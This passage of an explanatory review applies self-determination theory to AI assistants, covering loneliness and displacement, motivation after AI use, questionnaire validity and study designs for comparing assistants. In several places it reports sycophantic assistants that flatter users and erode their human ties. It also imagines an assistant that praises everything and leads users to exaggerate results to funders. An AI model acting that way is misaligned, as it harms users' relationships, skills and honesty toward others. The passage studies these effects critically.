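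Relationships motivation theory helps explain why the distinction matters. Supporting someone's autonomy means trying to see things as he does and respecting his decision, and a friend can do both while telling him he is being unfair. An assistant that can stay warm only by agreeing isn't giving him this kind of support. It may also damage the man's relationship with his sister, even as he grows closer to the assistant. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic assistant became less willing to repair it than people whose assistant was not sycophantic.

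### What happens over weeks

According to Sahandi and Banks, earlier research found that AI companions relieve loneliness in the moment by making people feel heard, but that heavy and emotionally dependent use can reduce human contact and make loneliness worse. The same person could experience both effects, so a single conversation can't show whether an assistant is replacing a user's contact with other people.

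The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is a better test because it included people who had no assistant. People who had the sycophantic assistant came to find dealing with others more work, which is roughly how displacement would begin. If the man finds talking to his sister harder each week while talking to the assistant stays easy, he may drift away from her without deciding to.

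*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), by a team from MIT and OpenAI, reports a longer trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

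The researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation. People decided for themselves how much to use it, and loneliness may have led some to use it more, so the trial doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely. Every group also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random, for example by giving some people a daily limit.

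### Telling satisfaction from a substitute

The table shows how a trial of several months might distinguish real satisfaction from the kind of substitute Deci and Ryan describe, for someone who has family and friends at the start.

| Measure | If the assistant helps satisfy the need | If it is a substitute that displaces people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood just after a chat | Better | Better |
| Loneliness on days without a chat | Falls and stays lower | Unchanged or rising |
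| Calls and meetings with other people | Steady or more frequent | Less frequent |
| Hours with the assistant | Level off | Keep rising |
| Effort of dealing with a difficult relative | No greater than before | Greater |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a questionnaire at the end of a session can't tell them apart. The third row is the most useful, and researchers can measure it without relying on anyone's feelings, by counting calls or asking the sister. They should ask about closeness to the assistant and closeness to other people separately, since an average of the two could stay the same while one replaced the other.

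Taking the assistant away is a less decisive test of relatedness than of competence. Someone who can no longer write a letter alone has lost a skill, but someone who badly misses the assistant may be dependent on it or may simply have lost something good, as when people grieve for a friend. What the person does next is more informative. Calling a brother, for example, shows that other ties have survived. If the person had people to call a year ago and now has none, the assistant may have replaced them.

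A harder case is a housebound man who has outlived his friends. The assistant can't displace people he doesn't see, and if it makes his evenings bearable, that is a real benefit whether or not it counts as relatedness. But suppose he also flourishes for years without human company, by measures such as sleep and depressive symptoms. People who think the experience of care is enough would expect this, while those who think relatedness requires reciprocity would have to accept that he didn't need reciprocity, or explain what he is missing and how anyone could tell.

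Researchers should therefore offer a third group human company, such as a weekly call from a volunteer. An assistant could easily help a lonely person more than being alone would, yet much less than the volunteer would. In a trial that compared the assistant only with being alone, it would look like a success.

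## Whether need scores can be read without knowing why people use the assistant

Ines and Paul write grant applications for the same charity with the same AI assistant. Ines uses it because she thinks the projects deserve the money, and because it gives her more time to interview the families they would help. Paul uses it because he is afraid of falling behind. After a month, both average 5.5 out of 7 for autonomy, competence and relatedness. A study that measured only these three needs would not distinguish them. But SDT is a theory of motivation, and it predicts that their different motives will lead them to behave differently later.

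An SDT researcher might object that the two are unlikely to score the same, because someone who acts from fear should report less autonomy. That's probably right if the questions are about Paul's working life. But if they are about the task, he is describing what it is like to redraft a paragraph, which he does without anyone supervising him.

### Motives for using an assistant

The table applies SDT's kinds of motive to AI use. The last column gives predictions that follow from the theory, not findings.

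| Motive | Why someone uses the assistant | What should happen later |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | Their manager counts log-ins | Use drops when the manager stops counting |
| Introjected regulation | They would feel inadequate if colleagues used it and they didn't | They keep using it, uneasily, even where it doesn't help |
| Identified regulation | It frees time for work they think matters | They use it where it helps and drop it where it doesn't |
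| Intrinsic motivation | They enjoy trying things out with it | They keep experimenting, whether or not their work benefits |

Paul's fear could belong in either of the first two rows. A promise from his manager might end the fear if he is afraid of losing his job, but it won't help much if he is afraid of being the sort of person who can't keep up. In the second case, his usage records could look like dependence. Such motives are plausible, since some young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* reported social pressure to use AI.

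Researchers also have to ask why people do the work separately from why they use the assistant. Paul may love writing applications and use the assistant only out of fear. If so, it could be taking over the part of his job he likes best. *Evolution of University Students’ AI Dependency and Creativity* uses a measure of "intrinsic motivation in AI use" that deliberately combines interest in AI with interest in the learning task, so a student who loves chemistry could get the same score as one who loves chatbots.

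Some research on AI considers people's motives for using it. *When does working with AI empower or entrap university faculty?* draws on a theory that distinguishes a passion people can control from one that controls them. The paper emphasises how teachers make working with AI part of their identity, rather than how intensively they use it.

### One unprompted suggestion

Halfway through an application, the assistant offers, unprompted, to move the budget into a table. The offer can have a different functional significance for each writer. Ines takes it as information that funders look at the budget early and that hers is hard to follow. Paul takes it as a reminder of how a competent colleague would have done it, and feels he had better accept. A third writer, who already doubts his ability, might take it as proof that he isn't up to the job.

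These meanings affect different needs. Ines has learned something about doing the work well and still feels free to refuse, so her competence should rise and her autonomy should hold. Paul feels pushed, so his autonomy should fall, although seeing the finished table may make him feel more competent. The third writer's competence should fall. All three writers' interest in the work should change accordingly. Ines should be readier to lay out the next budget herself, while Paul may do so only if something prompts him.

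An average could hide all this if the scores of people like Ines and people like Paul cancelled each other out. The logs wouldn't help either, because both clicked "accept". Paul may well accept more suggestions than Ines, and the company could mistake that for a sign that he finds them useful.

There is little direct evidence about unprompted suggestions. *The New Social Image* asked 50 people to judge descriptions of workplaces and found that highly competent and proactive AI could reduce people's sense that the work was theirs and that it was meaningful. Real suggestions might affect people differently from imagined ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, makes an argument close to the idea of functional significance, that AI's effect on motivation depends on whether workers experience it as, for example, a resource, a threat to their jobs or a form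 of surveillance.

A better test would keep the suggestion's wording the same and randomly vary whether a manager can see who accepts it. The researchers would ask people beforehand why they use the assistant, and ask them right after the suggestion whether it felt like help or pressure. They would then say the session's work was done and leave each person alone for ten minutes with a fresh application and no assistant. Deci used a free period like this in his early experiments to see whether people would continue working on a puzzle when they didn't have to.

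SDT predicts that more people, especially those like Paul, will feel pressure when the manager can see their choices, and that those who feel it will be less likely to work on the new application. If they were just as likely to work on it, that would count against the theory. The test could also show that need scores predict who carries on just as well without people's reasons, in which case researchers wouldn't need to ask about motives for this purpose.

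### Interest after the assistant is gone

Fortune (2025) reported on four experiments by Wu and colleagues on how motivation changes when people go back to working without AI. About 3,500 people did everyday writing tasks, such as drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked without it on the second. Their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

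One possible explanation is contrast. Writing an email yourself may feel tedious just after ChatGPT has written one for you, and the feeling may be gone by the next day. This effect would still matter to someone who switches between the two all day, but it wouldn't be a lasting loss of interest.

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a similar experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues with about 270 professionals. For the first task, the researchers told some to write without AI, some to develop their own ideas with AI, and some to copy and paste its answers. Everyone did the second task without AI.

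After the first task, people who had copied reported up to 29% more enjoyment and satisfaction with the result than those who had written by hand. But their sense of ownership was nearly 20% lower, and their confidence in working without AI and their sense that the work was meaningful were each nearly 10% lower. Confidence and meaning were still lower after the second task, when the copiers were also 21% less satisfied with what they had written than people who had written by hand both times. People who had worked with the AI on their own ideas largely avoided these effects.

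A company that measured only enjoyment after the first task would have concluded that copying was best. However, the copiers were following an order to paste in somebody else's words. Under SDT, that should feel controlling with or without AI. Someone who gladly lets an assistant fill in a dull form might lose nothing. The experiment also took only 20 to 30 minutes.

People's behavior without the assistant may be more informative than what they report. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, people could skip any problem, and wrong answers were not penalized. After the assistant was removed, the AI group skipped 20% of the problems in the first experiment, compared with 11% for the control group. In the better controlled experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a gap that could be chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a clearer difference, 8% against 1%. Liu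 and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, so that normal effort feels excessive. But they didn't ask about interest, and people might also skip a problem because they have had less practice and can't do it.

People may also be less interested during the assisted work itself. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), creators' intrinsic motivation averaged 4.93 for work they made alone and 4.08 for work they made with AI, a difference of half a standard deviation. Extrinsic motivation was also lower with AI, but by less than half as much.

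Some people may lose motivation without using AI at all. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), programming students said that just knowing what AI could do affected their motivation. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang tested a related idea in *When AI Does the Work* (2026) with 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants rated three slogans about drinking more water, which were attributed to either an AI or a human professional. Those told the slogans came from an AI were 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer one of their own, a relative drop of about 13%. Most of the effect came from the Dutch sample, and participants found the task only very slightly less meaningful. Nikolova and colleagues also cite a study by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people work harder on a later task.

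Other results are more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who were free to use AI while learning about a technical topic enjoyed it 11% more. The students wrote an unaided essay a week later, but the researchers didn't ask how much they enjoyed that. They did ask whether students had looked up anything more about the topic in between, a rough sign of interest. Only 5% had, with no reliable difference between the groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting interest. *Revising with Humans and AI* found no significant difference in motivation to write between language learners who got feedback from teachers, from AI or from both.

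There is reasonable evidence that people find unaided work less appealing just after an AI has done similar work for them, but much weaker evidence that this loss of interest lasts. It's unclear whether Ines or Paul would lose more interest. Paul's fear might make the assistant feel more controlling, but if Ines enjoys writing more than he does, she has more interest to lose.

### Overuse: need density and unmet needs

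According to Rigby and Ryan's need density hypothesis, people can overuse a game and find it hard to stop because it satisfies their needs so quickly, reliably and often. A player gets a clear goal, a choice of how to reach it and proof of success within minutes, while the rest of life may take months to offer as much. An assistant could have a similar pull. It answers Ines within seconds at any hour and tells her what works in her draft, while her funders take four months to reply and usually say no.

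A rival account is that people overuse a technology because their needs are unmet elsewhere. If Paul feels useless at work and has nobody to talk to at home, he may spend his evenings with the assistant because it is the one place where he feels capable. If this account is right, a faster or more encouraging assistant would pose little danger to someone with a satisfying life, whereas on the density account it could be dangerous even to them.

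The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If density is the problem, the company could make the assistant less rewarding to return to. If Paul's life is the problem, he might respond to that change by finding another chatbot, and a better job or more companionship would help him more. Both accounts could be partly right, since the gap between what the assistant offers and what the rest of their life offers may draw people in. High need satisfaction during use isn't automatically reassuring, because under the density hypothesis it helps make overuse likely.

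The evidence from games is mixed. In a 2009 survey by Przybylski, Weinstein, Ryan and Rigby, players whose needs were poorly satisfied in life were more likely to describe an obsessive passion for games, which supports the rival account. But the survey couldn't show whether the unmet needs or the obsessive passion came first. *All BANG, little buck* found that players' need satisfaction was at best weakly related to how much they played in the short term, which counts against a simple version of the density hypothesis. However, overuse might take months to develop and affect too few players to show up in an average.

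For chatbots, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It reports a trial with 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, in which a browser extension blocked access to AI assistants. Losing access made people less lonely, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the typical user relied on ChatGPT to fill a gap in their social life. But the average regular user isn't a compulsive one, so the unmet-needs account could still be true of a minority.

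Researchers could compare the accounts directly by measuring how well people's lives satisfy their needs, then randomly giving them an assistant that replies at once or one that sends all its replies in the evening. The most informative group would be people with satisfying lives who get the instant version, because the density hypothesis predicts that some of them will come to use it more than they want to, while the rival account predicts that few will.

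### Who accepts AI in the first place

People's needs may also influence whether they start using AI. *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) describes Liebherr and colleagues' study of 35,018 internet users in 35 countries. The study used a 2023 survey that asked people about their three needs and whether they would let an AI teach their child, diagnose an illness, advise them on a minor mental health problem or act as a day-to-day companion.

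Competence was the most consistent predictor of willingness to accept AI in these roles. People who felt more capable in their own lives were more willing to accept an AI doctor or teacher. Those who felt more autonomous were more open to an AI companion or mental health adviser. Relatedness didn't reliably predict willingness worldwide, although it mattered more in some cultures.

The result for relatedness doesn't fit the idea that people mainly want AI companions because they lack human ones. But the companion in the survey was meant to help people with day-to-day tasks, so many respondents may have pictured an assistant rather than a friend. Liebherr and colleagues also caution that they measured needs with single-sentence questions, which may have meant different things in different cultures, and that agreeing to an imaginary AI doctor is easier than trusting a real one.

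In the Sub-Saharan African group of countries, 62.5% would use the AI companion, compared with 32.9% in the Nordic group. *Who lets AI take over?* (2026), a related study of 30,994 people, found that countries differed by nearly 30 percentage points even after the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes and circumstances. An international comparison of users with non-users could therefore largely reflect differences between countries.

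These prior differences can make a harmful assistant look helpful. Suppose the people who will take up an assistant start with an average competence score of 5.0, and those who won't start at 4.5. Over a year, the assistant lowers its users' scores by 0.3, while the others' scores stay the same. In a survey at the end of the year, users average 4.7 and non-users 4.5, and a careless researcher credits the assistant for the difference. Prior differences can also make a helpful assistant look harmful. If lonely people are the most likely to take up a companion app, its users may be lonelier than other people even if it helps them.

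The same problem affects *From AI use to positive functioning* (2026), which surveyed 379 employees once to see whether trust and need satisfaction link AI use to wellbeing. Employees who already felt capable may have been quicker to find good uses for AI. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve the problem, because some people may use AI heavily out of fear.

Measuring people before they start using an assistant would help, but random assignment would help more. The deactivation trial recruited only people who already used ChatGPT, so it didn't have to compare them with people who had never wanted it. But random assignment can also change why people use an assistant. If a researcher tells Ines to use one for a month, she no longer uses it only because she thinks it helps the families.

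Contractor and Reyes partly avoided this by allowing students to use AI instead of requiring it. About 70% of the students allowed to use it did, presumably for much the same reasons as usual, and the researchers compared everyone who had permission with everyone who didn't. A study of assistants at work could do the same and ask people beforehand why they would use one, so that it could show whether access affects people like Paul differently from people like Ines.

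## Whether need questionnaires could favour the less safe assistant

Suppose the charity that employs Ines and Paul is thinking of replacing their AI assistant. Half the staff try one candidate for an hour, the other half try another, and everyone fills in a questionnaire about autonomy, competence and relatedness. The charity plans to buy whichever scores higher. It could pick the less safe one even if everybody answers honestly. The questions may measure these needs poorly, or they may only show how well the needs were met during that hour, when the charity cares about the next few years.

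### How good the questionnaires are

Psychologists call a questionnaire valid when its scores support the conclusions people draw from them, so the same questionnaire can be valid for one purpose but not another.

Games researchers have mostly used the Player Experience of Need Satisfaction scale (PENS). In 2009, SDT researchers wrote that the scale had passed two rounds of confirmatory factor analysis on survey data from 2,000 regular players. This method checks whether people's answers group together as the theory predicts. As far as Tyack and Mekler know, nobody has published the analysis. PENS is also proprietary, and its owners haven't made the full questionnaire openly available.

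Other researchers can test the scale on their own data, so the missing paper is not evidence that the scale is bad. *Audio Matters Too* (2022), a study of customised game avatars, defends the autonomy questions on the grounds that they have held up in several empirical tests. But Tyack and Mekler consider a newer scale, the Player Experience Inventory, more consistently sound.

The wording is a bigger problem for anyone studying assistants. One of the autonomy items quoted in *Audio Matters Too* is "The game provides me with interesting options and choices." This item measures choice rather than willingness. If the charity adapted it, an assistant that offered eight versions of every paragraph would probably score well. Factor analysis wouldn't reveal the mistake, because answers to several questions about options can correlate strongly with one another. *Audio Matters Too* also points out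 that the autonomy score has predicted whether players intend to keep playing and would recommend the game. The score is therefore useful for predicting engagement, but an assistant that made people dependent might also score well.

According to the Center for Self-Determination Theory, researchers built the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale to cover satisfaction and frustration equally. The Center cites studies in which satisfaction mattered for growth and wellbeing, while frustration was especially good at predicting problem behaviour and mental illness. But Murphy and colleagues concluded that the scale probably doesn't validly measure frustration. FORRT's *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scales*, an online record of attempts to replicate their work, lists one attempt, a successful one by Payne and Schimmack (2025). They found evidence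 that the scale measures three needs, each on a single line from frustrated to satisfied, and warned against drawing separate conclusions from the satisfaction and frustration scores.

German data offer some support to both sides. *How Can Students Feel More Vital Amidst Severe Restrictions* surveyed university students during the coronavirus pandemic. A statistical model with separate satisfaction and frustration scores for each of the three needs fitted their answers well. But the two scores for each need correlated at between −0.76 and −0.92. At −0.92, either score accounts for about 85% of the variation in the other, so the second adds little. People also tend to answer negatively worded questions a bit differently whatever the subject, so the frustration items could group together statistically even if they measure nothing distinct.

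This dispute is about one scale, and it doesn't show that having a need thwarted is the same as having it go unmet. Bartholomew and colleagues, using another questionnaire, found only a moderate correlation between the two in athletes. *Measuring Psychological Need States in Sport* presents a scale that covers a third state, "unfulfillment", alongside satisfaction and frustration. Such a scale might help to tell a dull assistant from a harmful one, if users can tell the three states apart when they answer. Safety researchers should keep asking about frustration, but also check whether the answers predict anything that the satisfaction score doesn't.

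### What rewording can change

Researchers often reword a scale about one part of life for use in another. *The roots of physics students' motivations* (2015) traces SDT scales about relationships, life in general and physical education back to questions in a single scale about work. That scale came from a 1992 study comparing how employees and their supervisors saw the workplace. The scale's developers used earlier writing about SDT to decide which need each question belonged to.

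Some researchers test the questions they have reworded. In *Social, Spatial, and Self-Presence as Predictors of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction* (2026), researchers asked 359 people who had used social virtual reality three adapted questions about each need. They found that the answers about each need agreed well with one another and that the questions seemed to measure the same thing.

Such checks are worth doing, but they don't show what people had in mind when they answered. If Paul agrees with "I feel capable at my job", he is probably thinking of his own skills. If the charity changes this to "I feel capable when I use the assistant", he may be thinking of what he and the assistant can do together. Answers to three questions reworded like this could agree even more closely than answers to the originals, because all three would share the same ambiguity. The word "others" was ambiguous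 in a similar way in Banks's survey of AI companionship.

Researchers could address this with a small pilot before the main study, asking twenty or thirty people to explain their answers aloud. They should then check whether the new score predicts the same outcomes as the old one. For example, feeling capable with the assistant may not predict who takes on a hard application, even if feeling capable at work does.

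### Encouragement from an AI interviewer

Three studies from 2026 measured the needs in different ways. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* used questions written for the study. Its 180 participants, split into six groups of 30, each did a mock job interview with an AI interviewer. Three groups tried different ways of correcting their recorded answers, and the other three received different kinds of feedback from GPT-4o.

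The researchers acknowledge that they didn't take their questions from a standard SDT scale, because they wanted to know what people thought of particular features. A mock interview would also barely change how someone answers a question about their whole life. With their own questions, they found a small difference that fits SDT well. People who could only edit the transcript of their answer felt more in control (3.68 out of 5) than people who could either edit or record again (3.49). Some of those with both options second-guessed which one to use.

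The results for feedback are more worrying. The researchers treated confidence as a sign of competence, and feeling acknowledged as a sign of relatedness.

| Feedback after each answer | Confidence | Felt acknowledged | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement only | 3.30 | 3.10 | 3.47 |
| Suggestions only | 2.93 | 2.70 | 2.97 |
| Both | 2.67 | 3.40 | 3.53 |

The researchers designed the encouragement to avoid all criticism and correction, and it produced the highest confidence, though its lead over the combined feedback narrowly missed statistical significance. A company that measured competence by the confidence score would choose the version that never told candidates what to improve.

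That might even be the right choice, if nervous candidates do better after some encouragement, but the study can't show whether they do because nobody scored the interview answers. The researchers recognise that encouragement alone gave people little direction, and most of their conclusions are about how candidates experienced the system. But they also conclude that well-designed feedback can give meaningful support in high-stakes interviews. To show that, they would need to know whether the feedback helped people in a real interview, where somebody else judges the answers.

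### Questions about a whole life for a weekly task

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors had to oversee an AI learning assistant. Each week they read at least five of its conversations with students and wrote comments on how it should have behaved.

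In the first and last of four questionnaires, the tutors rated 21 statements about their lives in general, such as "People in my life care about me." Their scores showed no clear change. This doesn't show that overseeing AI has no effect on people's needs, because there were only eight tutors and the oversight was a small part of their week. They could have hated the work and still felt that people cared about them.

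Faas and colleagues didn't make that mistake. They reported the result in an appendix and relied mainly on workshops and weekly meetings. They also asked separately about the tutoring job and the oversight task, using questions adapted from research on work design. The tutors felt much less connected to other people when overseeing the AI than when teaching, a difference that the questions about life could not have detected. The researchers still had a good reason to include the broader scale, because someone who oversees AI all day might take the boredom home, and only questions about life outside work would reveal that.

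The questions about the task had a weakness too. In week nine the tutors got a new interface, and afterwards the "mastery" scores of all but one tutor rose. The three mastery questions were whether the task itself showed tutors how they were doing, whether other people gave them feedback, and whether they had clear goals. The new interface included an inbox with feedback on tutors' comments, so the higher scores may reflect little more than tutors noticing the inbox.

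The study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. The tutors remained unsure whether their comments made any difference, and the researchers had changed the assistant only once in response to them. A company that relied on mastery scores alone could end up with overseers who feel well informed but still miss serious errors.

Counting missed errors would have been difficult in any case, because the tutors had no agreed standard. One tutor realised they had called something a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues point out that no one can measure how well overseers detect errors without first deciding what counts as one.

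Tutors liked a new feature for sharing interesting chats with one another, and one said that it created "a sense of community". Yet all but one of them gave the task the same relatedness score as before, or a lower one. The researchers suspect that experiencing some connection made the tutors more aware of how little the task offered. If so, people's standards can change during a long study, and scores may fall even when there is a real improvement.

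### Simulated people with simulated needs

The third study, *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had no human participants. Its researchers invented seven caregivers who had each learned that day that a close relative had dementia. GPT-4.1 played each caregiver in a conversation of up to ten turns with each of four AI advisers, one of which was also GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 then read the 28 transcripts and filled in TENS-Life, one of the METUX questionnaires.

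Simulating people makes sense here because testing unproven advisers on people in a crisis could harm them, and real crises differ too much for a clean comparison. In a simulation, every adviser could talk to the same seven invented caregivers in the same crises.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest on satisfaction minus frustration, at 4.16, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 4.14. GPT-4.1 scored 3.52, and Mistral Medium scored less than half of that. The scores reflected differences in behaviour. By GPT-5.4's count, Mistral Medium offered solutions too early about four times per conversation, while the others did so once or less. It was also the most likely to claim, without justification, that it understood how the caregiver felt.

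But the Center for Self-Determination Theory describes TENS-Life as a measure of how technology affects a person's needs in life overall, and these caregivers had no lives outside the transcript. For every caregiver, GPT-5.4 gave three of the four advisers the lowest possible score for frustrating relatedness. In a survey of real users, that would be evidence that nobody felt isolated, but it means very little here, because one conversation can't cut an invented person off from friends over the following months.

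The researchers refer to the advisers' "support" for needs and describe these results as being about the advisers' behaviour, which is the best way to understand them. A questionnaire written for users is now a benchmark of advisers' conduct, with a language model as the judge. The researchers warn that the scores don't measure human feelings, and that their statistical comparisons are only exploratory because they rest on seven profiles. They think their method could help organisations choose between models. It might help rule out an adviser that lectures people in distress, but it couldn't justify choosing an adviser that scored 4.16 over one that scored 4.14.

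GPT-5.4, the only judge the study used to score the needs, may be biased. It comes from the same company as one of the advisers. It didn't rank that adviser first, but a second judge would have been a better safeguard. A model might also give higher scores to the warm phrasing that models tend to produce.

The study's emotional measures have a related problem. Stress seemed to fall a little with all four advisers, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them. They caution that the apparent relief may come partly from one model echoing another's language.

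To test whether a model can stand in for users, researchers could have real people talk to several assistants and complete TENS-Life after a few weeks. A model would read the same conversations and predict their answers. If its predictions ranked the assistants in the same order as the people's answers did, simulation could serve as a cheap first test. The researchers plan to have clinical psychologists rate some of the conversations, which would help show whether the model judges conduct well, but not how the advice affects anyone's needs.

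### An invented choice between two assistants

The numbers in this example are invented. The charity assigns its staff at random to one of two assistants. Assistant A drafts whole sections of an application and praises whatever the writer adds. Assistant B asks what the project is for, comments on the writer's draft and leaves most of the writing to them.

The first study lasts one session, and participants rate only their need satisfaction during the task, on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose another team keeps the same groups going for four weeks, then asks participants how the assistant has affected their lives and has each of them write a short application without the assistant. Readers who don't know who used which assistant mark these applications out of 100.

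| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| **After one session** | | |
| Autonomy | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Competence | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Relatedness | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Mean of the three | 5.57 | 4.87 |
| **After four weeks** | | |
| Satisfaction in life, mean of the three needs | 4.43 | 4.80 |
| Frustration in life, mean of the three needs | 4.10 | 3.07 |
| Satisfaction minus frustration | 0.33 | 1.73 |
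| Application written without the assistant | 52 | 64 |

The first study favours A by 0.70 points. A scores higher on every need, so reporting the three scores separately wouldn't change the decision. Testing more people would only make the charity more confident in that decision.

After four weeks, B is ahead by 1.40 points on needs and 12 points on unaided writing. Perhaps people using A enjoyed the speed but gradually came to feel they couldn't start an application without A. People using B may have found its questions tiresome on the first day and useful by the third week.

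Most of B's lead on needs comes from the frustration questions. On satisfaction alone it leads by 0.37, which the charity might have dismissed as too small. The combined score doesn't depend on who is right about the frustration scale. If satisfaction and frustration are opposite ends of one dimension, subtracting one from the other uses all the questions.

The first study did not meet several of the conditions for applying SDT soundly. The charity asked about a task but drew a conclusion about people's working lives, and it did not ask about frustration. It also did not say beforehand why either assistant should affect competence. If it had tried, it might have realised that a tool that writes most of an application can make people feel effective whether or not they learn anything.

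Meeting those conditions still wouldn't have revealed the gap between 52 and 64. SDT is a theory about motivation and wellbeing, and none of its questionnaires test how well someone writes.

The first study would have picked the right assistant in some circumstances. If staff need help for only an hour a year, the session is nearly all that matters. The 12 points may also be unimportant if the assistant is always available and somebody else reliably checks its work. Some harmful assistants are also unpleasant from the start. If A had nagged and interrupted people, they would probably have given it low scores within the hour, and the first study would have saved the charity four weeks.

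The longer questionnaire could fail too. It favours B in this example because A's users came to feel what was wrong. If A had led them to exaggerate their results to funders without noticing, their scores might have stayed high. Someone would have had to check the applications against the charity's records to find the exaggeration.

The example shows that this error can happen, but not how often. Part of it resembles the experiment Penn State described, in which pasting in an AI's answers was enjoyable but left people less confident about working without AI. But that experiment didn't show one assistant scoring higher than another on the three needs after one session and lower later. To learn how common such reversals are, researchers would have to run both kinds of study on perhaps twenty pairs of assistants and count how often the higher-scoring assistant changed.

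### A study that could catch the error

A better study would recruit about 600 grant writers from many charities and randomly offer each of them A, B or no new assistant for three months. They would decide how much to use it. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the size of the difference in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.3, that is 16/0.09, or about 178. Starting with 200 in each group allows for some to drop out.

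Before anyone gets an assistant, the researchers would ask people why they might want one and measure how well they write and spot mistakes without it. They would also give everyone a general questionnaire about satisfaction and frustration in life. The group without a new assistant would repeat it at the same times as the others, which would help show how much scores change because of the season or workload.

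The researchers would then match each questionnaire with behaviour at the same level.

| Level | Questions about satisfaction and frustration | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A single task | TENS-Task, in weeks 1 and 12 | Whether people rewrite, accept or reject the assistant's suggestions |
| Grant writing as a whole | TENS-Behaviour, every month | An unaided application, and a draft with planted errors to find |
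| Life | TENS-Life, every month | Evenings spent with the assistant, attempts to cut down, and contact with colleagues and friends |

Planted errors provide the missing standard, at least for matters of fact. If the researchers change a budget total or the number of families a project has helped, everyone can agree that the new figure is wrong.

The researchers would publish their predictions before collecting any data. They might predict that A will score higher than B for competence in the first week, but that by the twelfth A's users will report more frustration of autonomy and competence in their lives than B's users. They would also predict that A's users will catch fewer planted errors. If the frustration scores predict nothing that the satisfaction scores don't, such as who tries to cut down on using the assistant, the researchers would combine the two scores, as they had said they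 would.

The charities should also agree on a decision rule in advance. They could reject any assistant whose users catch clearly fewer errors than people working without an assistant, however high its need scores are. If they averaged all the measures instead, high scores from enough pleasant sessions could offset a false claim in an application.

The researchers would take the assistants away after three months and test everyone again a month later. If A's users write as well as the others by then, they may only have been out of practice. If they still write worse, or have stopped applying for difficult grants, the harm has continued after they stopped using the assistant. The researchers would also ask about sleep and depressive symptoms, which they can measure without asking about the three needs.

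Those last measures could be used to test SDT. Suppose A frustrates people's needs in life more than B does, by a margin the researchers set in advance. According to SDT, A's users should then be worse off. It would count against the theory if they slept just as well as B's users, had no more depressive symptoms and persisted just as long with hard applications, provided the estimates were precise enough to rule out a difference that matters. SDT's defenders couldn't easily reply that people had met their needs elsewhere, because the questions about life would already have covered that.

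If A's users felt competent, slept well and enjoyed their work but missed most of the planted errors, that would count against the questionnaires as a test of safety, but not against SDT. SDT doesn't claim that people who feel competent can spot a wrong budget total, so the charity would have to test that separately.
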